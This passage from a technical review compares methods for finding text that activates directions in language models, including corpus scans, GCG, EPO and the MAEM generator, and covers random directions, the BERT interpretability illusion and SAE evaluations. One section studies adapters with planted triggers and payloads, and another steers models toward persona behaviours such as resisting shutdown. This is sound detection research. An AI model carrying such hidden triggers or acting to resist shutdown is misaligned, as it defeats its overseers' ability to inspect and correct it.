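| Corpus scan, 10 million tokens | 0.572 | 0.562 | 6.3 |
| GCG | not run | 0.390 | 274.5 |
| EPO | not run | 0.396 | 932.0 |
| MAEM, one text | 0.759 | 0.746 | 0.05 |
| MAEM, best of 8 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.4 |
| MAEM, best of 64 | 0.850 | not reported | 3.35 |

The running times are not directly comparable. The scan's 6.3 seconds is based on 512 targets sharing one pass over the corpus. MAEM's times cover only writing the texts, not training the generator or scoring the results. The study measured the time for 64 texts and estimated the times for one and eight by assuming that time is proportional to the number written. GCG and EPO tried almost the same number of candidates (76,800 and 76,500), and EPO was slower mainly because it also calculated each candidate's cross-entropy.

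The differences in score are too large to be due to chance. On the 64 shared targets, GCG scored an average of 0.172 lower than the corpus scan (95% confidence interval 0.128 to 0.217). GCG beat the scan on 20% of targets, and EPO beat it on 12%. A single MAEM text beat the scan on 92% of the full set of targets, so MAEM's lead does not depend on choosing the best of several attempts. Extra attempts help progressively less, since going from one text to eight raised the average score by 0.063 and going from eight to 64 raised it by 0.028.

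The natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words, scored 0.567 with one output and 0.612 with the better of two. Its descriptions were about as close to the target as the best passage in 10 million tokens, even though its training did not reward this kind of match. It often quotes words that fit the original context, which probably raises its score.

#### A disadvantage for GCG and EPO

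GCG and EPO were at a disadvantage because they optimised the plain cosine, while the study ranked all the methods by the centred one. Suppose again that every activation is the sum of a shared mean of length 10 and a prompt-specific part of length 5, perpendicular to the mean. A prompt whose specific part is perpendicular to the target's has a plain cosine of 0.80 with the target and a centred cosine of 0. If the search then finds a prompt whose specific part has the same direction as before but a length of only 1, the activation is more generic and the plain cosine rises to 0.89, but the centred cosine, which the table reports, is still 0.

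Nobody has checked how often this happened, but the choice of score did affect the ranking of GCG and EPO. GCG led by 0.034 on the plain cosine, while EPO led by 0.006 on the centred cosine, well within the margin of error. De Schamphelaere and colleagues point out that they never ran either method on the centred score, so their results don't set an upper limit on what these methods could achieve.

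MAEM's reward also used the plain cosine, but MAEM had already learned from millions of examples to write text that matches a direction, whereas GCG and EPO started each search from 32 random tokens. Individual EPO runs suggest that these searches often got stuck. For a target at the end of "the productive future R&D", EPO's three final strings had centred cosines of 0.45, 0.19 and 0.02. The best string contained "future research agenda", which is roughly the right topic. However, the best corpus passage scored 0.58, and several MAEM texts scored almost 0.9.

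MAEM's lead varies with the kind of target. On 512 SAE features, the expected best activation from eight MAEM texts exceeded the corpus maximum for only 30%. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also mention an earlier run on SAE features in which GCG did better than MAEM. That run used different features and a different version of the generator, so its results can't be compared directly with the published ones, but they are a reason not to treat the table as a general ranking.

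### Random directions in Qwen3.6-27B

MAEM did far worse on random directions. Over 512 of them, a single text scored 0.0485 on average, which corresponds to an angle of 87.2°. With scores this low, it is unclear whether the generator was using the direction at all.

It probably was, though only a little. If a text has nothing to do with a random direction, the expected maximum cosine over its n tokens is at most

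√(2 ln n / d)

even if the activations are closely related to each other. MAEM's texts had at most 64 tokens and the stream has 5,120 dimensions, which gives a limit of 0.040. The measured average of 0.0485 had a standard error of only 0.0003, so it is clearly above this limit. MAEM therefore wrote text that leaned slightly towards the directions it received, despite never having trained on random ones.

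The corpus scan did somewhat better. In the 320-million-token scan by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, the best plain cosines with 16 random directions ranged from 0.057 to 0.075 and averaged 0.065, an angle of 86.3°. The scan could choose from about five million times as many positions as a single MAEM text contains, so this result doesn't show that scanning is the better method for random directions. The study reports no best-of-eight score for MAEM on random directions and no GCG or EPO results for them.

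### Converting z-scores to cosines

The Pythia and Qwen results for random directions, a push of 7.5 standard deviations and a cosine of 0.065, are compatible because a projection can have a large z-score and still have a small cosine. The z-score compares the projection with how much it usually varies along that direction, while the cosine compares it with the length of the whole activation.

In the Pythia study, each of the 5,120 standardised coordinates has a variance of about 1. The squared length of a typical activation is therefore about 5,120, and its length is about 71.6. The projection onto a typical random direction has a standard deviation of about 1. A prompt with a z-score of z and an activation of typical length then has

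cosine ≈ z / √5,120 = z / 71.6

| Z-score | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.045 | 87.4° |
| 5.7 | 0.080 | 85.4° |
| 7.5 | 0.105 | 84.0° |
| 10 | 0.140 | 82.0° |
| 41 | 0.573 | 55.0° |

A prompt that reaches 7.5 standard deviations, which random sampling would almost never find, still produces an activation 84° away from the direction. The squared cosine is 0.011, so only about 1% of the activation's squared length lies along the direction. If the prompt also makes the activation twice as long as usual, the cosine halves to 0.052.

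Layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B also has 5,120 dimensions, so the same conversion allows a rough comparison of the two studies. The corpus maximum of 0.065 corresponds to about 4.7 standard deviations, and MAEM's 0.0485 to about 3.5. These figures are consistent with the Pythia results. The conversion is only approximate for the corpus maximum, because a plain cosine includes the mean activation. Thompson and colleagues did not publish the cosines needed for a direct check.

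The last row of the table shows that real activations are easier targets than random directions. A search would have to push about 41 standard deviations along a random direction to match the corpus scan's average score on real activations. No search is likely to manage this, because for over 99% of random directions in a space this size, every 12-token prompt stays below a cosine of 0.23, or about 16 standard deviations.

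### EPO against the corpus scan

The conversion doesn't explain why EPO beat the corpus scan in Pythia-12B but lost to it in Qwen3.6-27B, and the two studies differ in almost every way that could affect the result.

| | Pythia-12B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | random directions, seven layers | activations from real text, one layer |
| Score that EPO optimised | standardised projection | plain cosine |
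| Score reported | z-score | centred cosine |
| EPO prompt length | 12 tokens | 32 tokens |
| EPO population | 8 prompts | 3 prompts |
| Candidates per EPO run | 76,800 | 76,500 |
| Corpus | 100 million tokens of the Pile | 10 million tokens of filtered web text |

Fluency explains part of the conflict. EPO's strings in the Qwen study had an average cross-entropy of 4.91, which would have met the Pythia study's limit of 6, although the two models' cross-entropies are not strictly comparable. In Pythia-12B, EPO beat the scan only without this limit. So in both studies, fairly fluent EPO prompts did worse than corpus text, slightly in one and by a wide margin in the other. But fluency can't explain the whole conflict, because GCG has no fluency penalty and still lost clearly in the Qwen study. Its strings had an average cross-entropy of 13.22, about the level of random tokens.

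Corpus size can't explain why EPO did worse than the scan in the Qwen study either. The Qwen scan covered only a tenth as much text as the Pythia scan, which should have made it easier to beat. The number of candidates per EPO run was almost the same in both studies, but the longer prompts in the Qwen study gave EPO many more possible swaps to explore. With 512 shortlisted swaps per position, a 32-token prompt has 16,384, compared with 6,144 for a 12-token prompt. Longer prompts can also express more, so it is unclear whether the extra length helped or hurt overall.

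The kind of target seems the most likely explanation to me for much of the difference.

When a direction comes from a real activation, a corpus scan can find passages similar to the text that produced it, but a random direction has no such text. If scoring high on a random direction requires a mixture of unrelated features, EPO has an advantage because it can combine tokens that nobody would write in the same sentence. A fluency limit rules out many of these combinations, which would fit the Pythia results.

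Other results also suggest that the target matters. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with the top 64 examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a corpus five times larger, for the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B. Even EPO's fluent prompts, with a cross-entropy of 4, had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than anything in the corpus, although they came from 60 EPO runs. In a forum post about the paper, Thompson and colleagues write that their method "achieves higher activations and similar perplexities to the training set". This is a fair summary of the results for neurons, but not for random directions.

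EPO did even better on SAE features. Graham and colleagues found that it beat the top corpus example on 95.1% of the features they compared, while GCG did so on 68.8%. They counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a much looser limit than 6. A cross-entropy of 9 is almost five standard deviations above the average for 12-token Pile slices, so some of EPO's winning prompts may have been far from ordinary text. The corpus examples may also have been easier to beat, because they came from Neuronpedia, where a scan can be as small as 4.7 million tokens.

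The conflicting rankings of GCG and EPO on SAE features show that the search set-up also matters. When Cardoso and colleagues ran EPO on features from the same Gemma model, even a beam search that uses no gradients did just as well, beating EPO on 50.2% of features.

No experiment isolates the cause of the disagreement between the Pythia and Qwen studies. Such an experiment would run EPO and a corpus scan in the same model, on both random directions and real activations, with the same score, prompt length and fluency limit throughout. If EPO beat the scan on random directions but lost to it on real activations, the difference in targets would explain the disagreement. If EPO lost on both, the score and the search settings would be more likely causes.

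## Directions with a known meaning: do the searches recover it?

A search can reach a high score without revealing what the direction represents. To test whether a search reveals the meaning, a researcher can build a direction with a known meaning, search for inputs, and ask a judge who doesn't know the meaning to name it from the texts alone. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did this in Qwen3.6-27B with steering vectors and with the vectors inside small adapters that they had trained to produce particular words.

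They compared MAEM with a corpus scan but did not run GCG or EPO on these directions. The closest test of token optimisation is in ContextBench, where Graham and colleagues ran EPO along a probe direction and found prompts close to a known trigger.

### Steering vectors

The first test used 334 concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. For each concept, the team averaged the layer-42 activations of 48 texts that express it, subtracted the average for 48 texts that do not, and scaled the result to length 1. MAEM had not trained on vectors of this kind.

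The judge was another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It read eight texts and picked one of ten concepts, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. All ten concepts came from the same genre, which made the test harder because concepts in a genre shared their negative examples and had similar vectors (median cosine 0.73).

The team also trained steering vectors for 119 persona behaviours, such as narcissism and resisting shutdown, using pairs of statements, one that the persona would make and one that it would not. The judge again had ten options, and choosing the opposite of the right behaviour counted as an error.

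| Source of the judge's evidence | AxBench concepts identified | Persona behaviours identified |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| J-lens (a list of ten tokens linked to the vector) | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Corpus scan, 10 million tokens | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Text from the model while steered | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| New texts known to fit the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |
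| Untrained copy of the model, vector injected | 19.5% | 13.2% |

MAEM and the natural-language autoencoder did not differ significantly, and both did much better than the corpus scan. The judge identified 93.7% of the AxBench concepts from one MAEM text each, compared with 42.8% from one corpus passage each. The untrained copy did only slightly better than guessing. When the judge received texts written for a different concept, it named that concept 97% of the time, so it was responding to the texts.

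MAEM did worse on AxBench's code and maths concepts, where the judge identified 69.5% of the code concepts and 42.1% of the maths concepts. Some of these concepts are hard to recognise from any examples, since the judge identified only 82.8% and 50.0% from new texts known to fit them. Sometimes the judge chose wrongly even though MAEM's texts fit the concept. For the concept of structured lists, all 64 texts were lists, but the items were about politics and the judge chose based on the subject.

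Picking from ten options is easier than naming a concept from scratch. The judge also had to pick one every time, so it would have assigned a concept even to texts found for a random direction. The test measures how well a method recovers a meaning that exists, but not whether it can detect that a direction has none.

### Planted triggers and payloads

The AxBench vectors come from the activations of real texts, which may make them easy targets for a text search. The second test uses vectors from a model's weights instead. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained 48 adapters, each of which makes the model write certain words (the payload) after a trigger. For example, one adapter makes it continue "Norway" with "rage, hate, destroy".

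Each adapter changes one matrix in the layer-42 MLP. For an input x, this MLP computes

W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

where σ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The adapter adds the product of two vectors, b and a, to W_up. This changes the MLP's output by

(a · x) × W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ b)

The read vector a detects the trigger, because a · x controls how strongly the adapter acts. The write vector, W_down b, only approximates what the adapter then adds to the residual stream, because the factor σ(W_gate x) also depends on the input. The actual change in the activation had an average cosine of 0.63 with the write vector, ignoring sign.

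Thirty-two of the adapters respond to a word and 16 to a three-digit code. The training data paired trigger sentences with the payload and other sentences with normal continuations. On new sentences, the word adapters produced their payload after 97.7% of triggers and 2.0% of control sentences. The code adapters did so after 95.3% of triggers, 0.1% of the other adapters' codes and 4.5% of near-miss codes.

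MAEM then generated 16 texts for each vector, and the team cut these to 32 tokens each. The corpus scan returned the 16 best 32-token passages from 320 million tokens. A text counted as a success if it contained the trigger or one of the payload words.

| Vector | Target | MAEM | Corpus scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | trigger word | 69% | 49% |
| Write | payload of a word adapter | 85% | 2% |
| Read | trigger code | 0% | 5% |
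| Write | payload of a code adapter | 21% | 2% |

The full scan covered only 16 of the word adapters. On those 16, MAEM's success rates were 61% for triggers and 82% for payloads, so the comparison has the same result.

For 29 of the 32 word adapters, at least half of MAEM's texts named the payload. MAEM failed completely on two, including one that links "satchel" to "glacier, tundra, permafrost". Even planted vectors don't have perfectly clean meanings, since 20% of the texts for the word adapters' read vectors named the payload. One text for the "lighthouse" adapter's read vector described "eruptions of lava from the lighthouse", although lava was part of the payload.

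When texts were scored against a different adapter's target, at most 2% counted as successes. MAEM's success rate on 16 random directions was 0%. These controls show that MAEM doesn't produce texts about volcanoes and neurons regardless of the vector it receives. The 0% rate doesn't mean that random directions are meaningless, because nobody knows what a correct text for one would contain.

#### Choosing the sign

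The success rates are upper bounds because De Schamphelaere and colleagues used the known target to choose each vector's sign. Reversing both a and b leaves the adapter unchanged, so the weights alone don't determine which way either vector should point. The team therefore tried both signs and kept the one whose texts named the target more often.

Averaged over both signs, the read vectors' success rate for trigger words falls from 69% to 35%. The study does not give this average for the write vectors, but it must be at least half of 85%, or 42.5%. Choosing the better sign can at most double a success rate, so it can't explain the difference between 85% and the controls' 2%. But choosing the better sign does make the task easier than a real investigation, where a researcher would have two sets of texts and no known answer to compare them with.

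The signs of a and b also depend on each other, but the team chose them separately. When they used the payload to choose both signs, 43% of the texts for the read vectors contained the trigger word.

### Correct texts with low scores

MAEM's texts usually named the write vector's payload but barely moved the activation along that vector. On the 16 word adapters with a full scan, the best of MAEM's 16 texts had an average cosine of 0.066 with the write vector. The corpus scan's best passages had a higher average cosine of 0.088 with the write vectors, and averaged 0.065 for random directions. However, the scan's passages named the payload only 2% of the time, compared with 82% for MAEM's texts.

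The scan had far more text to choose from, so comparing the scan's best passage for a random direction with MAEM's best text is slightly uneven. A single MAEM text averaged 0.056 on the write vectors and 0.0485 on random directions, a difference of less than half a degree in angle.

A low score is therefore poor evidence that a direction is meaningless. Someone who ran a search on one of these write vectors without knowing its meaning, and looked only at the cosines, could easily have mistaken it for a random direction.

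The low scores make more sense if the write vector mainly affects the model's later output rather than recording its input. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found a similar division among SAE features in two Gemma 2 models. They applied the unembedding matrix to each feature's direction to list the 20 tokens it should promote most. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list, and its output score measures how much more likely the listed tokens become when the feature is amplified.

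Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 and made the model write about hair, but its input score was 0. Similarly, text about volcanoes may not activate the vector that an adapter uses to make the model write "volcano". Mishra and colleagues compare steering to a brain-computer interface, which can move a muscle without the usual motor signals.

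#### Reading the vector instead of reaching it

If MAEM's texts barely activate the write vector, MAEM probably succeeds by identifying the topic directly from the vector. It could have learned during training to write about the topic a vector represents, whether or not the text produces a high cosine.

There is good evidence that language models can learn to describe what activates a direction. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to do this with directions inserted as if they were tokens, but did not reward it for writing text that activates them. On SAE features it had not trained on, its descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with existing labels. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, and an untrained model scored 40.1.

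This explanation makes MAEM's texts harder to verify. Running a write vector's text through the original model gives a score close to that of a random direction, even when the text is right. Readers therefore have to trust the text as a description, but *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) warns that such descriptions may reflect the describing model's knowledge rather than the target model's.

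That problem can't explain the results for the planted payloads. The team paired triggers with payloads arbitrarily and gave MAEM only the vector, so the information about the payload must have come from the vector. A researcher studying an unfamiliar direction has no list of payloads to check the output against.

### Features the generator misses

SAE features provide a different test because a corpus scan can confirm that some text activates them. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested MAEM on 512 features from a dictionary of 131,072 that it had not trained on. The expected best activation from eight texts was below the SAE's threshold for 11.3% of these features. For 6.5%, none of 64 texts reached the threshold.

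Most of the failures were on rare features. In the rarest quarter, the best of eight texts activated the feature 62% of the time, compared with at least 97% in each of the other quarters. In a separate sample of about 2,000 features, MAEM did well on those for words and topics but often missed those that depend on a position or pattern in the text.

| What the feature responds to | Features not activated by any of eight texts |
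|---|---|
| Template | 37.7% |
| Copy of earlier text | 34.4% |
| Numbers | 27.3% |
| List or table | 25.2% |
| Named entity | 14.2% |
| Word | 4.5% |
| Topic | 1.6% |

This fits the adapter results, in which MAEM never recovered a three-digit trigger code.

Ordinary text can activate the features that MAEM missed. In a scan of 60.8 million tokens, these features activated a median of 2,760 times, and their strongest activations were typically 8.6 times the threshold. When another language model received 16 of a feature's corpus passages but not its direction, the best of its eight texts activated 95.3% of features, compared with 88.8% for MAEM. When MAEM failed, its texts were usually coherent but about a related topic.

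The failure rate also depends heavily on the dictionary. For 512 features from a dictionary of about 2 million, eight MAEM texts activated the feature only about 46% of the time, even though MAEM had trained on other features from the same dictionary. The larger dictionary may contain narrower features that are harder to match, but the team did not test this.

A corpus scan can miss features that other methods can activate. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as "dead", meaning no text in its corpus had activated them. They built prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses, and activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features and 9.1% of the dead MLP features. In 73% of the successes, a start-of-text marker and one other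 token were enough. Such short prompts are unusual, so we may learn little from them about what the features do in ordinary text.

#### Does one direction contain enough information?

De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that some features are hard for any model to interpret from a single direction, because the direction doesn't contain enough information about the context in which the feature activates. For example, a feature might activate on a line break inside a particular kind of table, while its direction encodes only the line break.

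The conjecture is about what a model can infer from the vector alone. The direction, the SAE's threshold and the original model together determine exactly which texts activate the feature. Corpus scans and token optimisation both test candidate texts on that model, so they could still find those texts.

The results of training MAEM on its failures are consistent with the conjecture. In one attempt, further training on passages that activate the missed features fixed 26 of the 2,000 sampled features but broke 304 others. A poor training recipe could also explain this result. The success of the model that received corpus passages is ambiguous too, because the passages gave it 16 examples to imitate as well as more information about the context. If the conjecture is right, natural-language autoencoders should fail unusually often on the same features, but the team has not tested this.

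### Narrow examples and narrow descriptions

A generator can write texts that activate a feature strongly but show only part of what the feature responds to. The team measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct texts a set contains. Eight MAEM texts for the same feature scored 2.2, compared with 2.9 for the top eight corpus passages and 3.4 for texts that a language model wrote after seeing 16 passages.

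To see how this affects interpretation, the team asked a language model to describe each feature from 16 examples. The same model then used the description to predict which held-out passages would activate the feature. With descriptions based on MAEM's texts, it identified 38% of the passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% with descriptions based on corpus passages. But it correctly rejected 99% of the passages that did not activate the feature, compared with 91%, so MAEM's descriptions were accurate but too narrow.

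One feature responds to language about scientific findings, such as "identified" and "revealed". MAEM's strongest text scored 16.98 on it, compared with 15.71 for the best corpus passage. But MAEM's top four texts all described an analysis that had identified numerous or dozens of known items, mostly compounds. The description based on MAEM's texts gave this template as the feature's meaning, while the one based on corpus passages covered research findings in general.

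Choosing 16 more varied texts from MAEM's 64 raised the acceptance rate only from 38% to 40%. All 64 may show the same aspect of the feature, in which case no selection would help much. The comparison also favours the corpus, because the held-out passages came from it and the explaining model received about twice as much text from the corpus as from MAEM. The team did not test shorter corpus passages, so some of the gap may come from length rather than variety.

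## Do the inputs found for arbitrary directions share a meaning?

The directions in those tests all had a meaning that the texts could reveal. A random direction has no known meaning, but its top examples may still share a theme, and a reader who notices it will naturally take it for the direction's meaning. Thompson and colleagues did not look for themes in the texts they found for 350 random directions in Pythia-12B, so the evidence comes from other models.

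### Top images for random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single units with random directions in image classifiers. They searched images that the network had not trained on. For each unit, they picked the images that activated it most, and for a random direction v, the images whose activations had the highest dot product with v. They tested a small network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs.

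The top images for random directions looked as closely related as those for single units. Among the digit images, those for one random direction seemed to share a loop at the lower left, and those for another a round stroke at the top. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning belongs to the whole space of activations rather than to individual units.

Szegedy and colleagues' evidence was a few rows of images, which they captioned knowing how they had chosen them. They did not use blind judges, count how many directions gave coherent rows, or show rows of randomly chosen images for comparison. Digits are also an easy case. The top images for one random direction were all 2s, and any ten 2s have strokes in common. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this kind of analysis doesn't explain how the network behaves on other inputs.

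*Network Dissection* (2017) replaced visual inspection with a count. It compared each unit's responses with a large collection of images whose regions were labelled with objects, parts, textures and colours, and found the concept that best matched the unit. The study applied this method to a layer of 256 units in an AlexNet trained to recognise places, then rotated the layer's activations f(x) with a random orthogonal matrix Q. Each coordinate of Qf(x) is a random mixture of the original units. As in the residual stream, the next layer can undo the rotation and leave the network's output unchanged, so the rotation changes only the choice of coordinates.

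The rotated layer detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original, and the count fell as the rotation moved further from the original units. The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

The two findings can both be right, because ten images may look alike without matching any labelled concept. The count also includes each concept only once, so a hundred rotated coordinates that all respond to grass would add only one to the total. But the result contradicts the claim that units and random directions are interchangeable.

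*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result using a score that needs no labels. The score is the average similarity between the five images that activate a direction most, as measured by another image network. The sum of two units' activations usually scored lower than the better of the two units alone. The similarity measure agreed only moderately with human judgements, and only in early layers.

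These results may not carry over to the residual stream. Image networks like AlexNet apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which distinguishes the units from other directions. The residual stream has no such function, so rotating it should matter much less.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the best test of random directions with human judges, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by its 768-dimensional final-layer activation at the marker token that BERT adds to the start of a text.

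The researchers had started with single neurons. In the Quora data, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the Wikipedia question-answering passages, they described dated events, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of bags and pockets. Anyone who used only one of these corpora would have had a clear but probably wrong idea of what the neuron represents.

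Bolukbasi and colleagues then showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron or a random direction, and others contained sentences chosen at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples. Two people checked each set for a pattern, which could be any property that at least three of the ten sentences shared.

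| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Annotators found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two, but the gap between either one and the randomly chosen sentences is far too large to be chance. The result varied by corpus. Both annotators found a pattern for 25 of the 27 random directions tested on Quora and Wikipedia text, but for only two of the six tested on novels.

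Visual inspection can be misleading. Based on the last row of the table, a single annotator would have found a pattern in about a third of the randomly chosen sets (14% plus half of 38%). Annotators also differed a lot in how many patterns they saw, from 0.56 per set for one person to 1.6 for another.

The patterns often changed from one corpus to the next. Bolukbasi and colleagues report an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, based on only 25 judged sets. They do not report this average for random directions.

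#### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

To explain the changing patterns, Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region of the space that one corpus occupies.
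- A local concept is a cluster. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, but no direction leads to steadily more of them.

They looked for directions of the first two kinds by sorting each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation, then checking whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. A random ordering would produce such a trend 1.7% of the time. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they tested had a steady trend, but only 1.9% had one in all four corpora.

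The 1.9% is close to 1.7%, but it is not due to chance. If the orderings were random and independent, fewer than one in ten million pairs would show a steady trend in all four corpora. So BERT has some global directions, but most trends found in one corpus do not hold in the others. The trends most often involved quotation marks and common words such as "can" and "is", so some of these directions may reflect style or sentence length rather than topic. The test covered only neurons, so it is unclear how often a random direction has a global trend.

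### Why extremes of clustered data look coherent

Local clusters are enough to make a random direction's top examples look coherent. Suppose 200,000 sentences form 1,000 topic clusters of 200 sentences each. Along some direction, the cluster centres have a standard deviation of 2, and the sentences in each cluster have a standard deviation of 1 around their centre.

With 1,000 centres, the highest is typically at about 6.5, the next at 5.9 and the third at 5.6. About ten sentences score above 8.3. Roughly six of them come from the highest cluster, because a sentence there reaches 8.3 at only 1.85 standard deviations above its centre, compared with 2.4 in the next cluster. Ten sentences drawn at random would have only a 4% chance of including at least two from the same cluster.

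This can happen even if the direction has no meaning. Some cluster has to rank highest, and in a different corpus it will be a different cluster. The list looks more coherent when the clusters are tighter. If the two standard deviations were equal, only about two of the top ten sentences would come from the highest cluster.

BERT's activations fit this explanation. A linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, so the corpora occupy different regions of the space. Bolukbasi and colleagues also compared the distances between a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. These distances overlapped more for directions with a pattern than for those without one, as expected if the patterns come from clusters.

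A few unusual sentences can also appear on many lists. On the Quora questions, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places across all 768 neurons. One question about a rap lyric was on the lists of 56 neurons. The illusion persisted after the team removed the furthest 1% or 10% of sentences, so these outliers don't fully explain it.

Conversely, a direction that mixes several meaningful features can produce inputs with no apparent theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of a direction that combines ten global concepts, in a corpus where each sentence expresses only one. Its top ten sentences might include one for each concept and appear to have nothing in common. Whether the inputs share a theme is therefore weak evidence of whether the direction has a meaning.

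### Scoring descriptions automatically

A stricter test checks whether a description of a direction's top examples can be used to predict which other texts activate it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied this test to random directions in the residual stream of a small Pythia model. It also tested SAE directions, the stream's coordinates, and directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA).

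The procedure used 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text. GPT-4 wrote a description of each direction based on five of the 20 fragments that activated it most. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activation at every token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. For example, a feature that GPT-4 described as the number 5, with weaker activation on names, scored 0.57. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11.

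SAE directions scored far above random directions in the early layers. Their lead over random directions shrank in later layers, where ICA directions scored about as high as SAE directions, and nearly disappeared in the last layer. The residual stream's coordinates scored no higher than random directions, as the rotation argument predicts. *Network Dissection* found the opposite for AlexNet's units. The Adam optimiser may give some coordinates unusually large values, but that evidently doesn't make them easier to describe.

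Half of the test fragments had high activations, so a description of the top cluster could score well on them even if it failed elsewhere. When the study used only randomly chosen fragments, all the scores fell substantially, but SAE directions still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers. SAE features have an activation threshold, whereas any positive projection onto a random direction counted as activation. The study found that this difference did not explain the SAE's lead.

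These results don't contradict the BERT annotations. An annotator needed to find only three similar sentences among ten, while a description must predict activations on text that wasn't used to write it. A random direction can easily pass the first test and fail the second. The two studies also used different models, and one scored whole sentences while the other scored individual tokens.

### Dictionaries trained on random transformers

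If descriptions score well because of what a model has learned, they should score badly for a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. In others, the team replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes leaving the token embeddings unchanged.

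For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description of the feature, then used it to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. Scores for trained and random transformers were similar in the larger models and differed more clearly in the smallest ones. In a control, a trained model received random noise instead of token embeddings, with new noise each time a token appeared. Its scores were close to chance, so the test can give a low score when the input has no structure.

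Heap and colleagues found that the features in trained and random models differed. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In random models, it generally stayed low because most features responded to only one or a few tokens.

It makes sense that a random transformer has such features, because token embeddings persist in the residual stream and a direction can therefore pick out one word without any training. The description "the word 'file'" is then accurate and predicts activations well. The top examples share a meaning, but it comes from the text and the tokenisation rather than from anything the model learned.

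Heap and colleagues also suggest that random layers preserve structure in their input. If an input is a sum of a few feature directions, Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, a sum of the same features with new directions. An SAE can still separate them. In their toy experiments, small random networks with nonlinear layers seemed to make the structure sparser. Heap and colleagues do not establish which mechanism matters most in transformers. Klindt and colleagues found a related effect in image networks, where directions based on clusters of activations scored higher than single units even before training.

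#### Replies and further tests

A forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, summarises replies by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers. The researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the method of generating and scoring descriptions.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, also compared SAEs for the trained Pythia-1B with SAEs for a random model. Those for the trained model did much better on most tests that use labelled concepts. The differences were clearest in sparse probing, which checks how well a few features can classify text, and in spurious correlation removal, which checks whether deleting chosen features removes an unwanted cue from a classifier. On a related test, targeted probe perturbation, SAEs for the random model scored higher.

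Chanin later found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the last two of these tests are too unreliable to use. Excluding them removes one result in favour of the trained model and the only result against it. Sparse probing is then the best evidence that labelled concepts can be used to tell trained and random models apart, though Chanin found that the remaining tests are also noisy.

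Labels help in image models too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) scored SAEs for the image model CLIP by how well their features matched human annotations. The scores dropped sharply with an untrained SAE or random activations.

Researchers can also check whether a feature reappears when they retrain the SAE from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features from a random GPT-2 could have high description scores but did not reappear. This check is useful for learned directions but not for directions drawn at random, which nobody would expect to reappear.

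### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random instead. In their main result, these partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Most of the paper's evidence doesn't address whether random directions are almost as interpretable as learned ones.

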